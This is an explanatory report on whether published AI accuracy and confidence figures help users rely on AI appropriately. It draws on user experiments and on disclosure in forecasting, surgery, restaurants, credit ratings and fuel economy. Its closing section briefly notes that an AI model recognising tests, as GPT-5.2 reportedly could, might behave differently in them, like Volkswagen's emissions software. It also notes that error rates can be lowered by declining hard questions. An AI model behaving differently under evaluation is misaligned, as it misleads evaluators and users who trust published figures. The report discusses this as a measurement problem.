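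The claim that disclosure undid the harm from the worst adviser needs some qualification, because final accuracy was almost the same whether or not people were told how accurate the adviser was. The change from first guess to final answer differed because the groups happened to start at different levels. About 31 percent of first guesses were right in the group not given the accuracy figure, compared with about 25 percent in the group given it, and people with fewer right guesses have fewer to lose by switching. The gain in final accuracy was clearest for the middle adviser, at six points, but the group given the figure was already about two points ahead in its first guesses.

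People also didn't make full use of the best adviser, even when they were told its accuracy. They could have scored 60 percent by adopting all its guesses, but those who knew this scored 46 percent. On average, they had rated their own guesses as about 60 percent likely to be right, but only about 37 percent were. People can use an adviser's accuracy figure to decide when to defer only if they also have a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

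The figure in this experiment was also more relevant than a published one can be, because it gave the AI's exact accuracy on the transcripts each participant saw.

### Stated accuracy and experience

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested figures more like those a developer would publish. In the first experiment, 1,994 American online workers predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of earlier cases. The model's predictions for the 40 dates were identical in every group, so only the stated figure could cause differences between groups.

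In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people who were told that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60 or 70 percent or given no figure. They ended up agreeing with the model in about 80 percent of cases, a modest increase from about 75 percent among people given no figure. Stating an accuracy of 60 or 70 percent had no effect, which fits Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation if people assume that an unlabelled AI is right roughly that often.

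Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent. The model's stated accuracy then explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in how often people switched to its prediction, down from about 6 percent before this feedback. Offering some participants ten cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the model.

A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the feedback. When people learned that the model had been right on only 55 percent of the first 20 dates, the accuracy they had originally read, 60 or 90 percent, no longer had a detectable effect on their reliance. When the model had been right on all 20, the original figure still had an effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies further apart, at 50 and 90 percent. The stated figure then affected reliance even after the model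 performed poorly, but observed accuracy also had an effect whichever figure people had read.

These results give publishers some reason to be careful. People followed the same advice more often when told the AI was 95 percent accurate than when told it was 60 percent accurate, so a flattering figure from an unrepresentative test can lead people to rely on a system more than they should. Yin and colleagues found that experience largely corrects the first impression, but their participants got an exact score after 20 cases. Chatbot users rarely get one, and many never find out which answers were wrong.

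People who aren't told how accurate a system is can wrongly believe that its accuracy is changing. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of simulated systems whose accuracy stayed constant. People thought the system that located objects in pictures was getting worse and the one that sorted texts by topic was getting better. In the picture task, people who had to correct the system's work in detail rated it as less accurate than people who only marked it right or wrong did. A published accuracy figure could help people check these impressions, although none of these experiments tested that.

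### Percentages, frequencies and analogies

People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't grasp what it means. Gaole He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who approved or rejected ten loan applications. For each application, people decided, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning a small bonus for every correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. A third read the figure with a comparison to something of similar reliability: a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

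The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who followed it every time would have scored 70 percent. People who were shown no accuracy figure scored 54 percent, and people who were shown the percentage scored 55 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw a comparison scored 48 percent, significantly less than the others. Neither the percentage nor the comparisons significantly affected how much people relied on the AI.

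Some participants had trouble with the comparisons. One thought the forecast was usually wrong and assumed the AI was too. Others didn't know how punctual French trains are. People rated familiar comparisons as more useful, but didn't make better decisions with them. A second study, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, also found no improvement in appropriate reliance. People who were comfortable with numbers did no better than the rest, which is further evidence against the theory that the percentage was too hard to understand.

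He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans. They didn't measure this directly, but 20 people in a pilot study got only 43 percent right without AI advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues found such overconfidence. He and colleagues also tested only one accuracy level, 75 percent, which may be close to what people expected. Their study therefore doesn't show that a figure of 50 or 95 percent would have been equally useless.

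Another option is to give a frequency, such as "of 100 answers like this one, 72 are right". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists this as one of four ways to present an AI's confidence. A model's raw confidence might be 82 percent when only 72 percent of similar answers are right, so the developer has to calibrate the score before turning it into a frequency. This requirement benefits readers, because a developer can print any internal score as a percentage but needs a record of results to make an honest statement about 100 similar answers.

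*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends expressing confidence as a suggested action where possible, and using numbers only where people expect them. "Check this dose with a pharmacist" is easier to act on than "72 percent". But verbal categories have to be defined, since people and chatbots use "likely" for different probabilities.

### How should researchers measure reliance?

In He and colleagues' loan study, people did much worse than the AI, which suggests they followed it too rarely. But half their errors came from agreeing with it when it was wrong, which suggests they followed it too often. These findings conflict because of how researchers usually measure reliance.

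Most researchers record a person's first decision, show them the AI's advice and then record their final decision. They focus on cases where the first decision and the advice differ, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses three standard measures for these cases. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person adopts, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

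Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that using these measures means judging people by information they didn't have. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. If the person can't tell which 60, they should follow the AI every time. By the usual definition, they would have over-relied on it 40 times, although no other policy would do better on average.

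Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. The appropriate level is whatever share the ideal decision-maker would adopt. To see how this works, suppose the AI also shows its confidence:

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
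|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Low | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high and the person otherwise, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50 percent. Now consider two users:

- Anna follows the AI in 50 cases but picks them at random. She gets about 50 right, 30 fewer than the ideal. Her reliance level is perfect, so her whole loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss.
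- Ben follows the AI in only 30 cases, all with high confidence. He gets 27 of those right, 2 of the other 20 high-confidence cases and 35 of the low-confidence ones, for a total of 64. No one who followed the AI 30 times could expect to do better, so his loss of 16 comes entirely from relying on it too rarely. This is reliance loss.

A published accuracy figure might help Ben by persuading him to follow the AI more often. Anna already follows it the right number of times, so a figure for the whole system wouldn't help her. She needs to pay attention to the confidence shown with each answer. If an experiment reported only the switch rate, Anna would appear perfect and Ben would not, even though Anna makes more mistakes.

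Guo and colleagues also measure how much mistakes reduce the payoff from decisions, because some mistakes matter more than others. If a person and an AI are almost equally likely to be right, it hardly matters which one the person follows.

### Confidence shown with each answer

People respond to seeing how confident an AI is in each answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people made predictions with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. On their own, they were right 65 percent of the time. They relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, and handed more decisions over to it even when they couldn't see its predictions.

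However, beliefs may respond much more than behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence strongly affected whether people believed its predictions. In the supplementary results, confidence accounted for 11 percent of the variation in belief but only 0.5 percent of the variation in whether people switched to the model's prediction, an effect that could be due to chance. The model's stated overall accuracy had a small but significant effect on switching, at 0.8 percent. This is a little surprising, because only the confidence helps a person tell one prediction from another.

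An AI's certainty can also make its users more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions. Their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain than when it was uncertain. Whether its advice was correct affected their confidence less, and the researchers detected no effect from the type of explanation it gave.

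Showing people an AI's confidence is risky if that confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and chose again. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. Only about a quarter of the people with an underconfident or overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was wrong.

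The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. While practising on ten photographs, they read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each of their decisions was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. They then worked through 30 photographs without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | AI's advice adopted (not told / told) | Gain in accuracy from the AI, in points (not told / told) |
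|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 |

In the first experiment, the calibrated AI improved people's decisions by about five points more than the other two AIs did, although all three were equally accurate. On their own, people were right about 65 percent of the time on average for these photographs. With the calibrated AI's help, a person at that level would have reached about 77 percent, better than either the person or the AI alone. Many of the other studies show only a change in trust or reliance, not an improvement in decisions.

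Once people were told about the miscalibration, about three-quarters of them recognised it, but their decisions didn't significantly improve. People with the overconfident AI went from adopting its advice too often to adopting it too rarely. Their rate of wrongly accepting its advice fell from 41 to 32 percent, but their rate of wrongly rejecting it rose from 73 to 80 percent. They also trusted the accuracy of its answers less, although that accuracy hadn't changed.

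The wording may have contributed to this overreaction. To illustrate overconfidence, it said that an AI might claim 90 percent confidence and be right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. A statement like "when this AI says 80 percent, it is right 70 percent of the time" might have worked better, because people could have corrected the number instead of discounting everything the AI told them. It would be safer still for the developer to correct the confidence before showing it. People also received both the warning and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect. Li and colleagues called an AI calibrated if its average confidence matched its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than a match at every confidence level.

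People can misjudge when to accept an AI's advice even if its stated confidence is well calibrated. Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors 30 diagnostic problems with an AI whose stated confidence was calibrated by design. After each one, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they went on to accept 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The differences are large, though the experiment was small, with 20 doctors in each condition.

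Srinivasan and Thomason had more success with an AI that adapted to its user's trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In tests with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20 percent. However, a product would need a measure of its users' trust, which the researchers couldn't predict well from behaviour alone.

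### Recent experiments with chatbots

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 5,151 people saw right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some people also saw the chatbot's confidence as a label or a percentage, some saw information about sources, and some saw neither. Both kinds of indicator had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people considered the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers with or without an indicator. The experiment measured impressions, not whether confidence indicators would stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

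Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these misunderstandings are, but a developer could publish perfect calibration data and still mislead someone who misreads "90 percent."

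In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same team, most checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources and less by using the chatbot's own confidence. Such checking is sensible, but confidence indicators might discourage it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed a language model's uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, on the relations stated in the answer, or on the answer as a whole. People who saw it on individual words agreed with the AI more often but weren't better at spotting its errors. Those who saw it on relations clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

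Markings on relations and on the answer as a whole also made people less confident in their own final answers, but markings on individual words did not. Lower confidence is good only if those answers were wrong, so it isn't evidence of better judgement by itself.

General warnings have the same limitation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about chatbot health information on 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards about specific risks, some tailored to health questions and some explaining how language models work. Everyone then viewed five prepared chatbot conversations on topics such as diabetes and loneliness. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But they didn't make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

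After reading the cards, people who knew more about AI felt more confident in these decisions, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking felt less confident, a difference hidden by the averages. The cards didn't change people's preference for chatbots over web searches for emotional companionship. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure reliance itself, and their cards contained risks rather than accuracy figures. Their results still suggest that an app could lower everybody's trust without helping anyone decide which answers to check.

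### Gig drivers and earnings estimates

Few studies follow people who use an AI tool for their own work. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The researchers compared four designs. The basic version showed average estimated earnings for the week and for each hour. The second gave daily instead of weekly totals. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The fourth also replaced "you will earn" with a more cautious statement about what a driver following the schedule would earn on average.

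Ranges increased drivers' trust in the tool, although the researchers had predicted that they would reduce it by making the possibility of error more visible. Drivers also trusted the tool more, and were more willing to plan with it, when they felt its estimates had been accurate. The cautious wording and the more detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

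A range can protect a tool's reputation. If a driver earns $500, a prediction of $600 looks wrong, but a prediction of $450 to $750 looks right. This offers some reassurance to developers who fear that admitting uncertainty will drive customers away. But greater willingness to use a tool doesn't necessarily mean higher earnings, and 51 people is a small sample for comparing four designs.

### Do short online tasks predict everyday use?

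Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved decisions with few consequences. Yin and colleagues found that small bonuses had no effect but warn that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might matter. Warren and colleagues' medical results also suggest that people are more careful when they see a risk.

A bigger difference is that participants usually made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Researchers need that first decision to measure reliance, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer of their own. They may then have nothing to compare its answer with, and need to decide whether to look for another source. Most of the experiments didn't let participants look anything up. The findings therefore apply more to a loan officer with a recommendation on the screen than to someone asking ChatGPT about a rash.

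People can also choose whether to consult an AI. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which people had to request the AI's prediction. Only a minority did, but they almost always followed it. An experiment that shows everyone the advice includes many people who would not have asked for it, so it may underestimate how closely actual users follow it.

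The experiments are most artificial in how they present the figures. Yin and colleagues repeated the model's stated accuracy beside every prediction. Li and colleagues made people spend at least ten seconds on the page about calibration and tick a box to confirm they had understood it. Zhou and colleagues imposed a five-second delay on each card. None of these participants had to open a system card, find the right page and remember the number a week later. The same figure in a document will almost certainly affect ordinary users less than it affected people in these experiments.

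There is little direct evidence on how many people notice such figures. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) observed that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. Later experiments have partly answered that question for people who are shown the figure. For figures published in documents, the US health department's claim that clinicians rarely opened model cards is a discouraging sign, although the department wanted to abolish the model card requirement.

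Professional buyers may be different, because they look for this information and compare products side by side. Yin and colleagues cite a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Stated accuracy, the source of the model and the amount of training data were among the features that influenced their choices most. But the models were fictitious, and the participants weren't buying anything. An experiment in which purchasing staff chose between real products using their published figures would be a much better test of whether disclosure improves choices.

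## What happened when other fields published performance figures?

Experiments on AI users can't show how companies respond once their figures are public. Weather forecasting, heart surgery, restaurant hygiene, credit ratings and cars have much longer records of public reporting. Publication changed behaviour in some of these fields, but the changes didn't always benefit the people it was meant to help.

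### Rain probabilities

The National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* set out how US government forecasters compare their forecasts, including probabilities of rain, with the weather that followed. Outsiders can do the same for private companies, because anyone can write down a forecast and check a rain gauge. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts from the company's website over 14 months, for 42 places in the United States:

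| Forecast made | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| 3 days ahead | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 6 days ahead | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| 8 days ahead | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12.0% |
| 9 days ahead | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8.2% |

The skill score is the percentage by which the forecasts improve on the Brier score from always forecasting the average frequency of rain. Users would have done better relying on that average than on forecasts made eight or nine days ahead.

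The forecasts were most biased at low probabilities. When the site gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 percent of the time (about 270 of 4,930 occasions). Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated. A reader who knew this record could have read a 20 percent forecast as about 5 percent and trusted a 60 percent forecast as stated.

The bias is more surprising given how the company defined its figure, which was the highest chance of rain in any single hour of a 12-hour period. The chance of rain at some point in those 12 hours is at least that high, so accurate hourly estimates would have made the published figure too low, if anything.

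Bickel and Kim suggest that this bias came from the way the company's forecasters edited forecasts, rather than from commercial caution, a common explanation because unexpected rain annoys people more than an unused umbrella. The forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities to fit. The software counted anything up to 29 percent as dry, so it apparently made little distinction between 5 and 25 percent. Forecasts more than six days ahead came almost entirely from computers and were much worse, so the human forecasters seem to have added both skill and bias.

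Even with good records, it can be hard to say which forecaster is best. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear best forecaster. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared the National Weather Service with two companies, using almost 13 million forecasts. These studies show that outsiders can measure calibration at little expense when the outcome is clear. They weren't designed to test whether publishing the results makes forecasters improve.

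### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because surgeons who take the sickest patients would otherwise look worse than they are.

New York calculates a surgeon's adjusted death rate by dividing the number of the surgeon's patients who died by the number of deaths a statistical model predicts for the same patients, then multiplying by the statewide death rate. If 8 patients die, the model predicts 6 deaths and the statewide rate is 3 percent, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 8/6 × 3, or 4 percent.

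Suppose the model gives ten of those patients a 5 percent risk of death, but the surgeon can see that their real risk is 20 percent. If she had turned them away, she would have had two fewer deaths on average, while the number the model predicted would have fallen by only 0.5. Her adjusted rate would have been 6/5.5 × 3, or about 3.3 percent, with no improvement in her surgery.

Early studies of New York's report cards found that fewer bypass patients died. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, objected that these studies included only the people surgeons had agreed to operate on. They looked instead at nearly 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so selection couldn't distort this group much. The researchers then compared the changes in New York and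 Pennsylvania with those in other states:

| Outcome | Change relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Previous illness of bypass patients | About 4 to 5 percent less |
| Bypass patients who died within a year | About 1 percentage point fewer |
| Heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year | 0.6 to 0.9 points more, all among healthier patients |
| Sicker heart attack patients readmitted with heart failure | About 2 points more |
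| All heart attack patients who died within a year | About 0.45 points more, of borderline significance |

Dranove and colleagues attribute a fall in deaths among bypass patients to surgeons operating on healthier people rather than to better surgery, and conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in their first few years. In an earlier survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 percent of referring cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill people.

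The report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sicker heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which probably treat difficult cases better. The long-run effect could be better than the measured one, since four years at most is too short for bad surgeons to retire or for hospitals to complete large investments. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post, concludes from this study and later work by Chen and Meinecke that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. If so, publication creates both the incentive to improve and the incentive to cheat.

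Better risk adjustment would help, but even an adjustment that is right on average gives surgeons a reason to avoid the sickest patients. A surgeon may do only a few hundred operations a year, so two or three unlucky deaths can put her near the bottom of the list. New York later stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, who are among the most likely to die. That removes the penalty for treating them, but those patients can't learn their own chances from the published rate. Dranove and colleagues propose reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital couldn't improve that figure by refusing to operate.

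### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every hygiene inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and lower scores appeared as numbers. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to put the card in the window.

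Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) is the best-known study of compulsory hygiene grade cards for restaurants. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90, but changes in the scoring rules accounted for about ten of those fifteen points. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

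The most influential finding about restaurant hygiene grades was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates about grading and reported that officials or commentators cited this finding in 61 percent of them. The three researchers had also believed the finding, and reexamined it only after trying to design a similar study in Seattle.

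Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected decades of data and found that just before that period, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in places that did not change their grading. In 1998, salmonella cases fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles County and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades too, they found almost the same apparent effect as in Los Angeles.

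In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That could explain similar falls after January 1998, but not those that began several years earlier. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation, so the grades may have had no effect on food poisoning.

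Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is stronger, because inspectors control the scores. In 1998 the county's public health director said the grades had made food safer, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County*, his only evidence was that the grades had gone up.

Later research gives reasons to distrust that kind of evidence. For some violations, Los Angeles inspectors can deduct either two or four points. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, found that restaurants close to a higher grade were 28 to 40 percent more likely to get the smaller deduction, even compared with cleaner restaurants. In inspections where this choice could decide the letter grade, manipulation probably improved the grade 27 percent of the time.

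Restaurant grading had different problems in other cities. Ho (*Fudging the Nudge*, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York, a good score was a poor predictor of cleanliness at later inspections, and settling disputes over grades took inspectors away from more serious health hazards.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, which gives agencies a reason to rate generously. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat whether certifiers report accurately and without bias as a central problem in research on disclosure.

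Credit rating agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish tables of how their past ratings turned out. The tables cover one, three and ten years and show how many bonds or borrowers kept their rating, moved to another or defaulted. At first the SEC let agencies choose their own methods, and in 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rating agencies' results weren't comparable.

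The rating agencies' choice of denominator was part of the problem. Suppose an agency rated 1,000 bonds ten years ago, 20 defaulted and the agency withdrew its ratings of another 200. The default rate is 2 percent if the agency counts all the bonds and 2.5 percent if it leaves out the withdrawn ones. Congress required comparable figures in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since 2015, agencies have had to start with every rating outstanding on a given date and report withdrawals in a separate column of a standard table.

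Investors can now compare the tables, but they still can't easily tell which agency is better. Agencies rate different borrowers, and a rating isn't a stated probability. If 1 percent of one agency's BBB bonds default and 2 percent of another's do, the first agency may be more accurate, or it may be stricter about giving a BBB. To find out which, an investor would have to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds and check which agency ranked the defaulters lower.

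A good record can also make investors overconfident when an agency starts rating new products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big agencies had published decades of default statistics for ordinary company bonds, and top-rated ones had rarely defaulted. The agencies then gave the same triple-A grade to complicated securities made from home loans. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. There is little evidence on whether the newer, standardised tables have made ratings more accurate or changed what investors buy.

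### Fuel economy labels

New cars in the United States have carried fuel economy labels since the 1970s. The figures come from laboratory tests in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Every model gets the same test, so the label is useful for comparing cars. For a long time it was less useful for predicting the mileage drivers would get, because the original city and highway tests involved gentle acceleration, mild temperatures and no air conditioning.

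The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has twice corrected the fuel economy figures on car labels. From the 1985 model year, it cut the laboratory results by 10 percent for city driving and 22 percent for highway driving before printing them. From the 2008 model year, it also used three more tests, covering fast driving, air conditioning and cold weather. The EPA expected this change to lower city figures by about 12 percent on average and highway figures by about 8 percent. The cars hadn't changed, so a buyer who compared an old label with a new one would have wrongly concluded that fuel economy had got worse.

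Europe kept using an outdated fuel consumption test even though a lot of money depended on the results through taxes and emissions rules, and manufacturers became expert at the test. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew from under 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in the mid-2010s. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and new cars now record their own fuel use on the road. In the first large set of these records, the gap was about 20 percent for petrol and diesel cars. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official amount of carbon dioxide, largely because drivers charged them less often than was assumed in the test.

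US fuel economy ratings rely heavily on manufacturers' tests of their own cars, but the EPA can repeat the tests. In 2012, after complaints from drivers, it found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars. The companies compensated owners and later paid a $100 million penalty.

It is less clear whether fuel economy information changes what people buy. The economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel ran experiments that gave new-car shoppers extra information, and found no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The experiments suggest that more detail wouldn't have helped much, but they don't show that the label itself is useless, because those shoppers could already see it.

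### When does disclosure work?

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They used restaurant grading as a better model, relying on the Los Angeles evidence. Part of that evidence now looks wrong, so the conditions below are plausible explanations of the five cases rather than proven rules.

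People need **a measure that lets them compare options**. Fuel economy labels provide one because every car is tested the same way. Diners in San Diego learn almost nothing from an A hygiene grade because nearly every restaurant has one. The measure also has to reflect what buyers care about. Phillip Leslie, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), doubted that a single grade would work for health insurers, because some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price.

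People should see the figure when they are making a choice. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, argue that information has to become part of the everyday routines of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it. A card in a restaurant window reaches people walking past, but not those choosing a restaurant at home. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at those with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made a second alert less likely. The scores were already public, so most of the benefit came from putting them where people were looking.

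**Users must be able to act** on what they learn. A diner can choose another restaurant, and someone who knows a rain forecast is biased can adjust for it. But a patient having a heart attack can't compare hospitals, and the best-rated surgeon may refuse to operate on someone who is very ill.

Finally, **the provider must gain more by improving than by gaming the figure**. This is the hardest condition to meet, because gaming often takes less effort. A surgeon needs years to get better but can turn a patient away in one conversation. Regulators can change this balance by how they design the measure. Counting all heart attack patients removes the reward for refusing surgery. Publishing a restaurant's score out of 100 instead of a letter makes a single point matter less, so the restaurant has less reason to press an inspector for it. Fung and colleagues conclude that a successful policy has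 to keep ahead of disclosers' efforts to find loopholes, as the EPA did with its tests, though slowly.

### How AI differs

Surgical report cards have to be adjusted for differences between surgeons' patients. AI testers can avoid this adjustment by giving every model the same questions. But just as surgeons can improve their figures by turning away high-risk patients, AI developers can lower a chatbot's error rate by having it decline difficult questions. Abstention counts reveal this in a test, but it is harder to detect in figures from production traffic, because users may stop asking questions that the system usually declines.

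AI models also change much faster than hospitals. New York's first report cards covered operations from the previous year, which was reasonable because most of the surgeons still worked there. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An annual report on chatbots would mostly describe models that people had stopped using. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests with every significant update. Rapid change leaves little time for a model's reputation to form, although a developer's record over several models might still be informative.

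Many AI tasks are open-ended, so no measurement can settle whether the system was right in the way a rain gauge can check a forecast. Two competent graders may disagree about whether a chatbot's business plan or summary of a long contract contains an error, and about how serious the error is. AI graders and human experts then have the same sort of discretion as a hygiene inspector choosing between two points and four. Calibration is also hard to define for such tasks, because there may be no single claim to assign a probability to.

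A car has one main purpose, so its label needs only a few numbers. People use the same chatbot for recipes, tax, programming and medical worries, and a good record in one area may not carry over to another, as investors in mortgage securities discovered. Chatbot users also get less feedback than drivers, because they often can't tell which answers were wrong. The complaints that exposed Hyundai and Kia came from drivers who could compare the label with their own petrol bills.

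On the other hand, a chatbot app could show a figure at the moment of choice and match it to the type of question, whereas a restaurant card can't change with what the customer orders. But whether that figure deserves trust depends on the test behind it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. Volkswagen's engineers had to build that deliberately, but an AI model that can recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 usually could, might behave differently in them even if nobody intended it.

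## How can outsiders check a published figure?

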